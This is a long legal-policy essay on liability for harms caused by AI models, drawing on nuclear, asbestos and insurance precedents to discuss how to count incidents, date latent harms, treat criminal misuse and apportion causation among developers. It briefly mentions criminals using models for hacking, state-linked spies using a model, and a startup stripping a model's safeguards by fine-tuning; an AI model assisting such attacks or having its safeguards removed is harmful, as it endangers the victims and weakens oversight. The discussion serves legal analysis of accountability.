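| Same defect | Separate, unless a court describes the defect broadly | Same incident | Separate |
| Same update | Same incident | Probably the same incident | Separate |
| Same developer | Same incident | Same incident | Same incident |

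Shared weights are a poor test of whether harms belong to one incident. The test would group all the harms a model caused for as long as its developer left it unchanged, even if they were unrelated. Yet after a small amount of fine-tuning, it could assign two patients' injuries to separate incidents even though both had received the same wrong dose for the same reason. It would also miss faults that come from outside the weights, such as a badly written instruction that the developer adds to every conversation.

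Grouping harms by a common defect matches most people's idea of one accident, but the grouping depends on how the defect is described. If the defect is "misplaces decimal points in doses", the bank's customers are in a separate incident from the pharmacy patients. If it is "makes mistakes with numbers", they may be in the same incident, along with anyone whose tax return the model got wrong. Engineers can often find the faulty line in ordinary software, but a model's mistake may come from millions of small changes to its weights.

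A defect can also pass from one company's model to another's. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that errors in a base model spread across applications and through later adaptations, and that harmful outputs can enter other systems' training data. If a second developer trained its model on the faulty labels and that model made the same mistake, the patients it injured would have been harmed by the same original defect as the first group. Under a single cap, both companies' victims would have to share a sum meant for one company's victims.

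An update is much easier to prove, because the developer's records show its version number and when each customer received it. But applying one cap per update would penalize careful developers. A developer that released fifty changes separately could face several caps, while one that combined them in a single release would face only one. Counting each wave of a gradual rollout as a separate incident would similarly penalize a developer for testing an update on a few customers first.

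A better rule would require both a common defect and a common release, and would start a new incident if the developer kept distributing the update after learning that it was hurting people. The bank transfers would then be a separate incident from the pharmacy overdoses. If the developer heard about the first overdoses on March 10 and still sent the update to more pharmacies on March 15, a separate cap would apply to the second group of patients. Kerr's reasoning about Dawson's Field offers some support for this, because he gave weight to whether one decision had caused the losses. The parties would still argue about what the developer knew on March 10.

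A shared attacker is a weak reason to count many harms as one incident. Suppose one criminal gang uses a model to break into forty hospitals over a year. Under the broker's form in the World Trade Center case, the break-ins might count as one series of similar causes, while the English arbitrators would probably see forty events carried out under one plan. A cap limits what the developer owes, and the developer may have failed in a different way each time. Investigators may also never find out whether one gang was responsible.

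Common control by one developer is the broadest origin on the list, and English courts have rejected something close to it. In *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp* (1995), an underwriter named Outhwaite had written 32 reinsurance contracts covering asbestosis claims without properly assessing the risk. The Court of Appeal held that his repeated negligence was not a single event. It distinguished a particular hurricane from a historical event such as the Hundred Years' War. A developer's poor safety culture would seem closer to the war, and so would not count as a single event.

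### The ARCH Act's twelve-month count

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model state bill published in July 2026, counts harms by developer. It imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, with no cap. One hundred deaths, or 500 substantial physical injuries or illnesses, would qualify if they came from a single event or from the "cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve-month period. Property damage would have to exceed $1 billion over twelve months, while significant disruption of critical infrastructure would qualify without any minimum number or period.

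The pharmacy patients would meet this test without having to prove that their injuries were one event, which could save years of litigation. California's SB 53 does not define "single incident", and Illinois's SB 3444 did not address when many injuries count as one event. Only the Illinois bill would have made anyone's compensation depend on the answer.

The ARCH Act adds deaths together if one developer's models caused them within a twelve-month period, even if they have nothing else in common. Sixty deaths from mislabeled medicine, 25 from a faulty ambulance dispatcher and 15 from a third product would reach the threshold of 100 if one developer's models caused them all. Two developers with 60 deaths each would stay below it. A developer whose models caused nine deaths a month would pass the threshold within a year, but one whose models caused eight a month would never reach it, even over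 a decade, because no twelve-month period would include more than 96.

One objection is that this rule could classify a model's harms as a catastrophe just because the model has many users. A model with 500 million users that causes one death a year for every 5 million of them will cause 100 deaths a year. A rival that is ten times as dangerous but has only 10 million users will cause 20. The safer model's developer would face strict liability, while the more dangerous model's victims would have to rely on ordinary law. The rule also ignores lives saved, so a medical model that prevented thousands of deaths could still count as catastrophic.

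A supporter could reply that a family shouldn't lose the benefit of strict liability because the other people killed by the same defect lived in different towns. If all 300 deaths from the pharmacy update had happened in one hospital, people would readily call it a catastrophe. This is a better reply than saying that the larger developer pays more because its models kill more people, which explains the size of the bill but not why the rival's 20 victims should have a harder case to prove.

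This is persuasive, but it supports adding up the harm from one defect. It doesn't explain why the ambulance deaths should count toward the same total. The Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), suggests a further argument when it says that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect if the evidence about design and training is kept inside a few companies' laboratories. Requiring patients to identify a common defect before they could use strict liability would leave them with much of the burden that strict liability is supposed to remove.

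A legislature could deal with that by presuming that similar injuries from the same version of a model share a defect. The developer, which has the records, could then try to prove otherwise. The pharmacy patients would need to show only that they had received similarly wrong labels while the same version was in use. The presumption would leave out some people whose injuries had a common cause but looked different, though they could still bring ordinary claims.

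The twelve-month count would be much more dangerous in a law with a cap. If everything a developer's models did in a year were one incident, the cap would become an annual limit. The pharmacy patients' $30 billion of claims would already be twice the $15 billion available. An unrelated accident in September with another $10 billion of claims would reduce the share of each claim that could be paid from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Some money would also have to be held back in the spring for accidents that had not happened yet. The ARCH Act avoids this problem because it has no cap. A capped statute could still use the annual count to decide when strict liability begins, as long as it applied the cap by defect and release.

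### Harms with no clear beginning

All of these rules require an event to count, but some of the harms that people attribute to AI build up so gradually that there may be no event. Tran uses a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly to sort risks by their complexity and by how long the response and compensation take.

| | Short time horizon | Long time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Financial loss from a chatbot's false answer | A nuclear generator accident |
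| High complexity | A financial crash or an attack on critical infrastructure | Environmental damage, persistent algorithmic bias, the erosion of reliable public knowledge |

Tran argues that AI does not fit into any single category, and the pharmacy update is a good example. Each claim is fairly simple, with a known patient, a wrong dose and a hospital bill, but together the claims involve thousands of businesses and perhaps dozens of legal systems. Tran expects disputes over how to define an "AI incident" that qualifies for insurance, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't propose a test.

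The harms in the bottom right of the table are the hardest to count. Suppose that for four years, 3,000 employers use a hiring model that ranks older applicants slightly too low. Nobody can say on which day the harm began, and most applicants will never know whether they would have got the job. Foxton's guidance would probably exclude this, because nothing identifiable happened apart from the losses. The ARCH Act would also exclude it, because its totals include only deaths, physical injuries and illnesses, damaged property and disrupted infrastructure.

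Tran also describes cases in between, in which small errors accumulate unnoticed in a system that stays in use for years. A hospital's scheduling model might delay a few urgent appointments every week until dozens of patients had died. If the fault arrived with a particular release, the rule based on a common defect and release could count those deaths as one incident. If the model drifted because the hospital kept retraining it on its own records, there might be no release that introduced the fault, and the drift might be a different defect at each hospital.

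## Harm that appears years later

A fault with a clear origin can exist for years before it hurts anyone. Suppose that in 2027 a coding model writes a billing program's login check with a flaw that lets outsiders in without a password. Thousands of clinics install the program in 2028. In 2031 criminals find the flaw and start diverting small payments from the clinics' accounts. An auditor notices the diverted payments in 2033.

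A definition could date this harm by its cause (2027), by the injury (2031) or by its discovery (2033). A liability statute that covered only events after January 1, 2030 would exclude the clinics if the harm were dated by its cause. If Congress doubled the cap in 2032, the higher cap would apply to them only if the harm were dated by its discovery. A two-year deadline for lawsuits, counted from the first theft, would expire in 2033, the year the auditor first noticed the harm.

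### Time limits for latent cancer

Radiation can cause a cancer that appears decades later, so lawmakers have had to choose between these dates for nuclear incidents since the 1960s. The 1963 Vienna Convention generally gave victims ten years from the incident to sue. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concedes in its commentary that too short a period would be unfair to people with hidden injuries. Many countries allowed thirty years for ordinary injury claims, but the drafters chose ten, partly because late cancers are hard to trace to a source and partly to spare operators and insurers decades of commitments that might never be called on. They also feared that waiting for late claims would delay payment to people whose losses were already clear.

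The revised treaty, in the IAEA's *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), allows thirty years to sue for death and personal injury and keeps the ten-year limit for other losses. A person who sued in time can usually enlarge the claim if the illness gets worse, until a court enters final judgment. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* reports that the revised Paris Convention made the same change for injuries. Dobson, in a note on the British version, expected the longer injury period to have more impact than the other changes there and linked this to a problem with insurance.

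American law sets no outer time limit on lawsuits after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO). The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* shows that Congress deleted the old twenty-year limit in 1988. Someone who developed leukemia 35 years after an ENO could therefore still sue, as long as they met the three-year discovery deadline.

Without an ENO, state deadlines apply, and they can be short. In the Third Circuit's *In re TMI* (1996), 42 people who blamed their illnesses on Three Mile Island had missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline. They had also sued in Mississippi, which allowed six years, but in 1988 Congress applied the law of the accident's state to all such cases, including old ones. The court upheld that change and dismissed the claims. Pennsylvania pauses its deadline until a person should have known that someone else had injured them, but this didn't help the 42, because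 they knew about their illnesses and the accident was well known. An ENO finding would have given them three years instead of two, which would have helped only those who had learned of their illness fairly recently.

Publicity is a poor substitute for notice when an AI model causes harm, because a patient may know about an injury for years without learning that an AI system was involved. So it matters a great deal what the claimant must discover before the deadline starts to run. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has the longest discovery period of these rules but seems to require the least knowledge to start it.

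| Rule | Limit counted from the event | Limit counted from discovery | What starts the discovery period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1963 | 10 years | At least 3 years, if national law sets a limit | Knowing of the damage and the operator liable |
| Vienna Convention, 1997 | 30 years for death or injury, 10 for other losses | 3 years | Knowing of the damage and the operator liable |
| United States, after an ENO | None | 3 years | Knowing of the injury and its cause |
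| ARCH Act | None in general | 6 years | Knowing of the injury |

Suppose a model's dosing advice kills 120 patients in 2027, their doctors blame the underlying disease, and investigators trace the deaths to the model in 2034. Because the families knew about the deaths in 2027, the ARCH Act's deadline, read literally, would have passed in 2033, a year before anyone could have sued. The wording in American nuclear law would give the families until 2037. A sympathetic judge might read "injury" to include its cause, but adding three words to the bill to say so would be safer.

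### Money for people who are not yet ill

A right to sue 25 years after an accident is worth little if earlier claimants have used up the fund, which is likely when the accident is large and liability is capped. The Vienna Convention and American law address this problem in opposite ways.

Under the 1997 Vienna text, injury claims normally take priority over property claims when there isn't enough money for both. But an injury claim filed after year 10 cannot reduce what earlier claimants receive. Suppose the fund holds $400 million and property owners file $500 million of claims in the first few years. If 100 people with cancer sue in year 9 for $1 million each, they are paid first, and the property owners share the remaining $300 million. If they instead fall ill and sue in year 15, the property owners' claims use up the fund and the cancer patients get nothing, unless the state adds money.

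When claims may exceed the American cap, the U.S. Code requires the court's distribution plan to set aside an amount for "possible latent injury claims which may not be discovered until a later time". If the fund holds $16.3 billion, known claims total $20 billion and the court expects another $5 billion in claims from future cancers, equal treatment would pay everyone about 65 percent of their claim and reserve $3.26 billion for the cancers. Without the reserve, the known claimants would receive 81.5 percent. If the cancer claims turned out to total $10 billion, the reserve would cover only about 33 percent of them.

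The American rule is fairer to late victims, but it depends on a forecast of later harm. Epidemiologists can estimate future cancers from radiation doses. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how many clinics thieves will rob through a flaw in a billing program, because that depends on the thieves and on how quickly the clinics install a fix. A court would probably have to hold back a rough amount and, after a fixed number of years, pay out whatever remained.

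Records made at the time of the accident would help. In 1990 a presidential commission proposed opening a registry of people exposed in a nuclear accident, monitoring their health and offering settlements to those who later developed a plausibly related illness. Congress had not adopted the proposal by 2018, according to A&O Shearman's *Latent Effects Compensation Under The Price-Anderson Act*, published that year. The law firm also doubted that a registry would have helped the more than 70 people who blamed their cancers on a nuclear fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and lost their case in 2017, because they could point to no single incident that would have shown when to open one.

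A software developer's customer records could serve as a registry from the day of release. They would list the clinics that had installed a billing program, for example, even if nobody yet knew the program had a flaw. No such list exists for a model that anyone can download and copy.

### Four ways to date an asbestos injury

American courts had to determine when a slow injury happened much more often in asbestos cases than in radiation cases. A manufacturer typically bought a new liability policy each year, and each policy covered injuries that happened during its term. A worker might inhale fibers in the 1960s and fall ill in the late 1970s, so the courts had to decide which year's insurer should pay. In *Guaranty National Insurance Co. v. Azrock Industries Inc.* (2000), the Fifth Circuit counted at least four answers, all interpretations of the same standard policy wording.

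The leading case for the broadest answer is the D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972 and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. Four insurers covered it at different times from the end of 1961, and each denied that it owed the full amount. The table shows how the four theories apply to an imaginary worker who breathed in Keene's fibers from 1964 to 1966, suffered lasting lung damage in 1972 and received a diagnosis in 1978. The last column shows how they apply to the clinics.

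| Theory | What fixes the date | Keene's insurer for this worker | The clinics' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Contact with the hazard | Insurance Company of North America (INA) | 2028, when they install the program |
| Injury in fact | Real damage, even if doctors could prove it only later | Hartford | 2031, when the thefts begin |
| Manifestation | Symptoms or a diagnosis | Liberty Mutual | 2033, when the auditor notices |
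| Continuous | The whole process, from exposure to manifestation | INA, Aetna, Hartford and Liberty Mutual | 2028 to 2033 |

In *Keene*, Judge David Bazelon chose the continuous theory because a company buys liability insurance to be certain it is covered. If only manifestation counted, insurers could stop covering asbestos once its dangers were widely known, as they did from about 1976, and leave Keene to pay for illnesses already developing in workers' lungs. If only exposure counted, a company would have no cover for illnesses that it could not have known about and that began before it first bought insurance.

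Bazelon held each insurer that covered Keene while an injury developed liable in full, up to its policy limit. Hartford wanted to divide the cost according to years of exposure, with Keene paying for the years when it had no insurance. Judge Patricia Wald thought charging Keene for its uninsured years was fair, and Bazelon conceded that her view was not unreasonable. He did not let Keene add the policy limits together, however. Keene could choose one policy for each injury and collect only up to that policy's limit. An AI cap needs a similar rule, or a claimant whose illness developed over ten years could argue for ten annual caps.

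The Fifth Circuit applied the exposure rule to Azrock, a maker of floor tiles, because inhaled fibers damage tissue before anyone can detect a disease. It thought an injury-in-fact rule would require a "mini-trial" for each worker to establish when the lungs' defenses had failed.

### Flaws that wait and weights that stay public

Unlike an asbestos fiber in a lung, a dormant flaw in a program does no damage, and many flaws never do any. Dating the clinics' injury to 2028 would count every clinic that installed the program as injured, including those that thieves never stole from. Injury in fact suits software flaws better, and it would often be easier to apply than it was for asbestos because bank records can show when the first payment went missing.

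Bazelon's worry about insurance still applies. If a researcher published the flaw in 2030, insurers could exclude it from the next year's policies. The developer would have no cover for the thefts of 2031, despite having paid premiums since 2027. A statute could prevent this by requiring the policy in force on the release date to cover all harm from that release. The release date could also determine the cap, which would suit a rule that counts incidents by common defect and common release. Congress would have to adjust the amount for inflation, because at 3 percent annual inflation a $15 billion cap set in 2027 would be worth only about $11.2 billion in 2027 dollars by 2037.

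The filing deadline should still run from discovery. *Keene* supports using different dates for different purposes. Bazelon gave little weight there to earlier decisions on when an "injury" starts a filing deadline, because the word serves a different purpose in an insurance policy.

Published weights are a harder case because the developer cannot withdraw them. The ARCH Act makes a developer that releases weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm "occurring within five (5) years of the date of release". The five-year limit applies to when the harm occurs, and the separate six-year deadline applies to when victims sue. If a developer published weights on January 1, 2027, an attack in December 2031 would qualify, and victims who learned of their injuries in 2034 could sue until 2040. An identical attack in February 2032 would not qualify under this provision, however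 soon the victims sued.

The bill doesn't define when harm "occurs", so the arguments from the asbestos cases would arise again. Suppose someone uses the weights to make a slow-acting poison, people drink it in late 2031 and the first symptoms appear in the spring of 2032. The harm would fall within the five years under the exposure theory, and also under the injury-in-fact theory if the poison had damaged their organs before the period ended, but it would fall outside under the manifestation theory. Claimants could also rely on the bill's general rule of strict liability, which has no such time limit. The bill doesn't state that the five-year provision controls open releases, though the drafters presumably meant it to.

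A decent argument for some time limit is that, if newer models keep overtaking older ones, a five-year-old model will add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere. That argument is much weaker for dormant code. A flaw the model wrote in 2028 doesn't become less dangerous because better models exist in 2033, and the clinics may still be running the program.

### Passing the threshold in month 20

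When a definition uses a loss threshold, slow injuries can also push an event over it after victims have settled or sued. Suppose a statute provides strict liability, a capped fund and channeling once an incident has seriously injured 100 people. A medical model recommends a drug combination that slowly damages patients' kidneys, and by month 6 it has seriously injured 80 people. Each claim is worth $2 million if it succeeds, but the lawyers see only a 40 percent chance of proving negligence, so 30 people settle for $800,000 each. The other 50 sue the developer and the clinics that used the model. In month 20 the number of seriously injured patients passes 100, and the incident qualifies under the statute.

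The fifty no longer have to prove negligence, so their claims are worth close to $2 million each if the fund can pay in full. But channeling ends their suits against the clinics, and a year of evidence about a clinic's carelessness may become useless. The thirty have signed releases, which courts normally enforce, and together they have given up about $36 million by not waiting. If the fund could pay only 30 percent of each claim, the thirty would have done better by settling, and the others would ask whether the settlement money should count against the cap.

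Price-Anderson offers a partial solution. After a nuclear incident, the government and insurers may make emergency payments without asking for a release, and each payment counts toward the final settlement or judgment. If an AI statute applied the same rule to settlements signed before the threshold was reached, each of the thirty could claim another $1.2 million. But a settlement would then no longer end the dispute, so developers would probably offer less money early on.

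The statute could also allow a finding based on probable damage. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the NRC count financial losses that a nuclear accident "will probably" cause when it decides whether the accident was an ENO. Casualties count only if they have already happened, and within 30 days of the event, so a latent cancer can never count toward the casualty test. In the kidney case, an official at month 6 would have seen more than thirteen new injuries a month and could reasonably have predicted the hundredth. Most of the settlements would then have taken place under the new rules. If the injuries had stopped at 92, the finding would have been wrong, but reversing it would have disrupted the claims a second time. Prediction would be much less reliable for the billing program, because the number of victims depends on what criminals do next.

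A fixed deadline gives more certainty. If the NRC publishes a notice asking for information about an accident and makes no finding within 90 days, the accident is not an ENO, although the NRC can extend the period. An AI statute could similarly stop counting injuries at month 12. The thirty settlements would stand, the fifty suits would continue, and patients who fell ill later would also sue in the ordinary courts. A rolling twelve-month count like the ARCH Act's would probably have the same effect here, because the last twenty injuries appear so slowly. But any deadline counted from the event would exclude the harms that take longest to appear and reward a developer for hiding early injuries. Counting from the developer's first report of an injury would reduce that reward.

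A provisional finding could start the special rules at month 6 and lapse if the count had not reached 100 by, say, month 36. Claimants could receive part of their money without signing releases and keep it whatever happened. Their lawyers would still have to prepare to prove negligence in case the finding lapsed, and suits against the clinics would have to wait while witnesses' memories faded. Insurers would also want to know who would cover payments made under a finding that later lapsed.

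For the kidney patients, an early prediction combined with payments that require no release seems the best of these arrangements. Dropping the loss threshold would avoid the problem, since every patient would be under the same rules, but bad medical advice from a model is probably too common for a special regime that begins with the first injury. Even without a threshold, compensation for a patient whose kidneys failed in year 9 would still depend on how much money the court had held back.

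## Misuse by third parties and proof that a model contributed

The thieves who robbed the clinics exploited a flaw that a coding model had introduced by accident. Other criminals use a model as a tool. When their victims sue, the developer can argue that a crime by an outsider is not an AI incident, or that the criminal would have succeeded without the model. Either argument could exclude the victims from a special liability regime.

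### Theft, sabotage and war in nuclear law

Price-Anderson covers nuclear incidents caused by outsiders' crimes. According to the NRC, claims can include incidents caused by theft or sabotage. If saboteurs blew open a truck carrying spent fuel and contaminated a town, the residents would have the same claims as after a road accident, because the definition of a nuclear incident depends on the material's hazardous properties and not on anyone's motives.

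The reactor owner might still have a defense, because in ordinary tort law an unforeseeable crime by someone else can break the legal connection between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Owners and their insurers give up this defense, among others, only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO). The waiver wording in an NRC document lists "unforeseeable intervening causes", including the conduct of a third person.

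The U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* excludes claims "arising out of an act of war" from public liability. A missile that destroyed a reactor would still cause a nuclear incident, but the victims could not claim on the fund, and the cap would not limit any other claims they brought. Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2211* shows a similar exception for combat and civil insurrection in the government's promise to pay for reactor accidents on American warships. The Vienna Convention also relieves an operator of liability if it proves that the damage was directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection.

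These provisions do not mention peacetime sabotage by a foreign government, which is the case an AI statute would most need to address. California's SB 53 has a narrower exception. In the Counsel Stack text, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". The exception would cover lawful use of a model by the American military, but not use by a foreign intelligence agency.

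### Whether an attacker's crime should count

The best reason to include misuse is that the hazard is a model's dangerous capabilities. Legislators worry about models that can help someone make a nerve agent, and a definition that excluded deliberate misuse would leave out the most likely way for such a model to hurt people. Victims also need another defendant, because the attacker may have no money, live abroad or never be identified. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts, and liability gives it a reason to do those things well.

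In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also argue that AI companies should be responsible for downstream harm even when others misuse their systems. They cite nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. That precedent is narrower than their conclusion because it requires a security failure. The waiver that applies after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) supports them better, since it prevents operators from contesting fault.

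The argument against making the developer pay is that the attacker chose the victim and intended the harm, while the developer supplied the same model to millions of people who used it lawfully. Telephone companies do not normally pay for frauds that criminals commit by phone. A reactor owner can control access to its site, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot refuse a request or close an account. Making that developer pay for an attack that happens four years after publication would do little to prevent the attack.

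If the special regime covered every crime that involved a model, it would also cover a lot of ordinary crime. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database of published reports, lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 in 2026 by mid-November. Some of the increase may come from better reporting. Any serious loss threshold would exclude most of these attacks, which is another reason to set one.

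The objection about control is weaker than it looks, because a developer that publishes weights has chosen to give up control, and one whose weights were stolen was responsible for guarding them. The objection has more force when someone else has substantially altered the model since its release. There is a good case for including misuse in a law that gives victims strict liability and a fund, because victims of misuse would otherwise have to rely on ordinary courts, where the developer's best defense is that someone else committed the crime. In an immunity law like SB 3444, including misuse works against victims, because the developer might owe them nothing for any attack the law covers.

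A definition limited to autonomous conduct would exclude most of the misuse reported so far. *AI Hacking Incidents* classifies only 25 of its 289 attacks as autonomous. The AI assisted a person in 197, and the other 67 were semi-autonomous.

### NotPetya and the identity of the attacker

A drafter might accept ordinary criminal misuse but exclude attacks by foreign states, as insurers try to do. That exclusion could lead to disputes like the one over the drug company Merck's losses from NotPetya.

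In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread to at least 64 countries and infected more than 40,000 of Merck's computers, about 10,000 of them within ninety seconds. Merck had 26 property policies with limits totaling $1.75 billion, but they excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack, but Merck disputed this.

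The insurers argued that any government action that reflected ill will was "hostile". On that reading, they would have had to pay Merck if a criminal gang had written the malware on its own, but would have owed nothing for the same damage if the gang had been working for Russian intelligence.

In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), Judge Currier of the Superior Court of New Jersey Appellate Division held that the exclusion required military action. An attack on a civilian accounting software company and its customers did not qualify, whether a private actor or a government was behind it. Eight insurers, which together disputed about $699 million of cover, therefore lost without any court deciding whether Russia was responsible. Currier declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

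Currier also reviewed older cases in which the attacker's identity did matter, and policyholders were covered partly because of their attackers' political status. In a case about the Pan Am jet that the Dawson's Field hijackers blew up in Cairo, a federal appeals court held that "war" in an insurance policy meant hostilities between entities that were governments at least in practice. In 2019 another appeals court refused to apply a war exclusion to losses from Hamas rockets, because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign at the time.

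K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) reports that insurers have since tried to write clearer exclusions. Lloyd's of London had already told its market in 2022 to exclude major state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies and to set out how the parties would attribute them. These exclusions suit cyberattacks better, but they require deciding whether a state was behind the attack, a question the New Jersey court was able to avoid.

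An AI statute that copied state-attack exclusions would soon run into the problem of proving who was behind an attack. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked a campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defense organizations to a known hacking group. Western intelligence agencies attribute that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A court would have to accept both links before applying the exclusion, and some of the evidence for the second would probably be secret. The developer would want to prove that its customer was a spy, while the victims would be better off if the customer were an ordinary criminal.

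Limiting the exclusion to armed conflict would make it easier to apply, because a court can usually tell whether a war is going on. The statute should also put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the exclusion, as New Jersey insurance law does. Victims would then be paid when nobody could establish who attacked them. The cap already limits what insurers could lose, which would answer their objection that a peacetime attack by a state could still be enormous.

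### Three ways to describe the link

A definition that includes misuse must specify how much the model has to contribute to the incident. A criminal may use a model to plan an entire attack or only to correct the spelling in a ransom note. The bills and laws discussed so far use different words for the required connection between the model and the incident.

Under SB 3444, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Enabling something normally means making it possible. That would easily cover a novice who could not have made a weapon without the model, but it might not cover a trained chemist who used the model to save a few weeks. A court could also read the phrase more loosely to include any substantial help.

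California's SB 53 covers risks that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution need not have been necessary, so saving the chemist a few weeks might count. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exception implies that a model can play some part in causing harm without contributing materially, perhaps by correcting the ransom note. A court deciding compensation would need a more exact standard.

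The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act requires harm "caused by" a model. To establish causation, a plaintiff must normally show that the defendant's conduct was both a cause in fact of the harm and a proximate cause, meaning close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. An attacker's crime can make proximate cause harder to prove. The bill expressly rejects the defense that a model acted autonomously, but it has no similar provision for a developer who blames a human attacker. Its stated purposes suggest that it should cover misuse, because they include sparing victims from having to prove an "absence of human control". Adding the nuclear waiver's words about the conduct of third persons would make that coverage explicit.

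A loose phrase of this kind helps victims in a compensation law, but in SB 3444 it would have widened the developer's immunity.

### One attack under four tests

Courts have several tests for deciding whether one contribution among many counts as a cause. Suppose an experienced criminal breaks into a payments company and causes $2 billion of losses. The criminal learns of a weakness from a public security bulletin and has a hosted model, A, do most of the programming. A second model, B, which has public weights and runs on the criminal's own computer, helps interpret the company's documents. The attack would not meet the hazard conditions in SB 3444 or SB 53, so the example tests only the wording of the causal link between a model and the harm.

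Imagine that experts agreed on the criminal's chance of success before the company repaired the weakness.

| Models available to the criminal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 percent |
| B only | 30 percent |
| A only | 60 percent |
| Both | 80 percent |

Under the but-for test, a model is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In an example where adding a model never turns a success into a failure, 80 of 100 attempts using both models, A and B, would succeed. Without A, only 30 of those 80 would have succeeded, so A made the difference in 50 of them, or 62.5 percent. B made the difference in only 20, or 25 percent. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more likely than not, so A would pass the test and B would fail.

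This result depends on what the criminal would have used instead. If a rival's model were as good as A, the criminal would have switched to it, and A's developer could argue that removing A would have changed nothing. The rival could argue the same if the criminal had chosen its model. With five equally capable models on the market, perhaps none would ever be a but-for cause.

Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for cases like this. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. Neither is a but-for cause, but letting both people who started them escape liability would be absurd. In California, a contribution has to be more than negligible or theoretical. A easily meets that standard, and B probably does too, since it raised the chance of success from 60 to 80 percent. The test suits SB 53's "materially contribute",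 but it gives a jury little help with how small a contribution is negligible. The security bulletin may also have been a substantial factor, so a statute would need to make clear that it covers only models.

**Added capability.** Another approach is to compare the model's help with what the attacker could have obtained elsewhere. The result depends on which alternatives count. SB 53's exclusion for public information counts only sources other than foundation models, so A's developer could not argue that a rival model offered the same information. Compared with using no model at all, A and B together raised the chance of success from 20 to 80 percent. The exclusion also applies only to information that a model outputs, so it would not cover the actions of an agent that carries out part of an attack.

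The comparison should also allow for the attacker's skill. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The models presumably added far more to that person's abilities than they would have added to an expert's. But if the test depended on this difference, compensation would again depend on who the attacker was: a company that lost $50 million to a beginner could use the special regime, while one that lost the same amount to an expert might not. A statute could avoid this by asking what the model would add for a typical user with some technical training, though expert witnesses would then argue about what that hypothetical user could do.

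Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumor. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and Sindell could not find out which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

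This rule does not help with A, because its developer's records identify it. It might help with B if investigators found signs of an open-weight model but could not tell which of three companies had published it. If a court assigned $500 million of the losses to B and the companies had 50, 30 and 20 percent of downloads, they would pay $250 million, $150 million and $100 million. But models differ, whereas every DES pill had the same formula. Criminals may prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, so a careful company with many downloads could pay for harm done with a careless rival's model. Download counts also exclude copies that users share with each other.

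No expert could reliably supply the percentages in the table, because estimates of what a criminal would have done with different tools would vary widely, and each side would hire experts who believed its version. Of these approaches, the substantial-factor test with a comparison against non-AI sources seems best for deciding whether victims can use the regime. It doesn't let each developer blame a rival or require an exact probability. Exact shares matter more when the developers divide the bill among themselves, and victims don't need to wait for them to do so.

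### The chain of development

For models built on other models, the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable for the whole loss, so victims can collect from any of them. The chain includes the developer of the original model, any developer that materially fine-tuned it and any that released its weights. It excludes developers whose role was too remote for any reasonable factfinder to consider it a proximate cause. A developer that pays can recover part of the money from the others, according to how much each contributed.

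The bill lists considerations for dividing the cost, such as each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities and how close its actions were to the harm, but it gives no formula. A court with figures like those in the payments example could average what each model added. A adds 40 percentage points to the criminal's chance of success on its own and 50 when added to B, for an average of 45. B adds 10 on its own and 20 when added to A, for an average of 15. A's developer would then owe three quarters of the $2 billion, or $1.5 billion, and B's would owe $500 million.

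However, the chain would probably not include both of those companies. The bill defines it as the developers of one model and its predecessors, and the criminal used two unrelated models side by side. Victims could sue each developer under the bill's general rule, but courts would have to divide the damages between the companies under ordinary state law. Because AI agents built on different models increasingly work together, the drafters may want to extend the clause to the developers of any frontier models that contributed to the same harm.

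The chain also leaves out small companies. Suppose a startup downloads a frontier model, removes its safeguards with a little extra training and publishes the result. The startup has never done a training run above the bill's computing threshold, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no liability under the bill. If someone used the altered model in an attack that was reasonably foreseeable, the original developer would pay for the harm, even though the startup's changes had made the attack much easier. The developer could not use the bill to recover anything from the startup.

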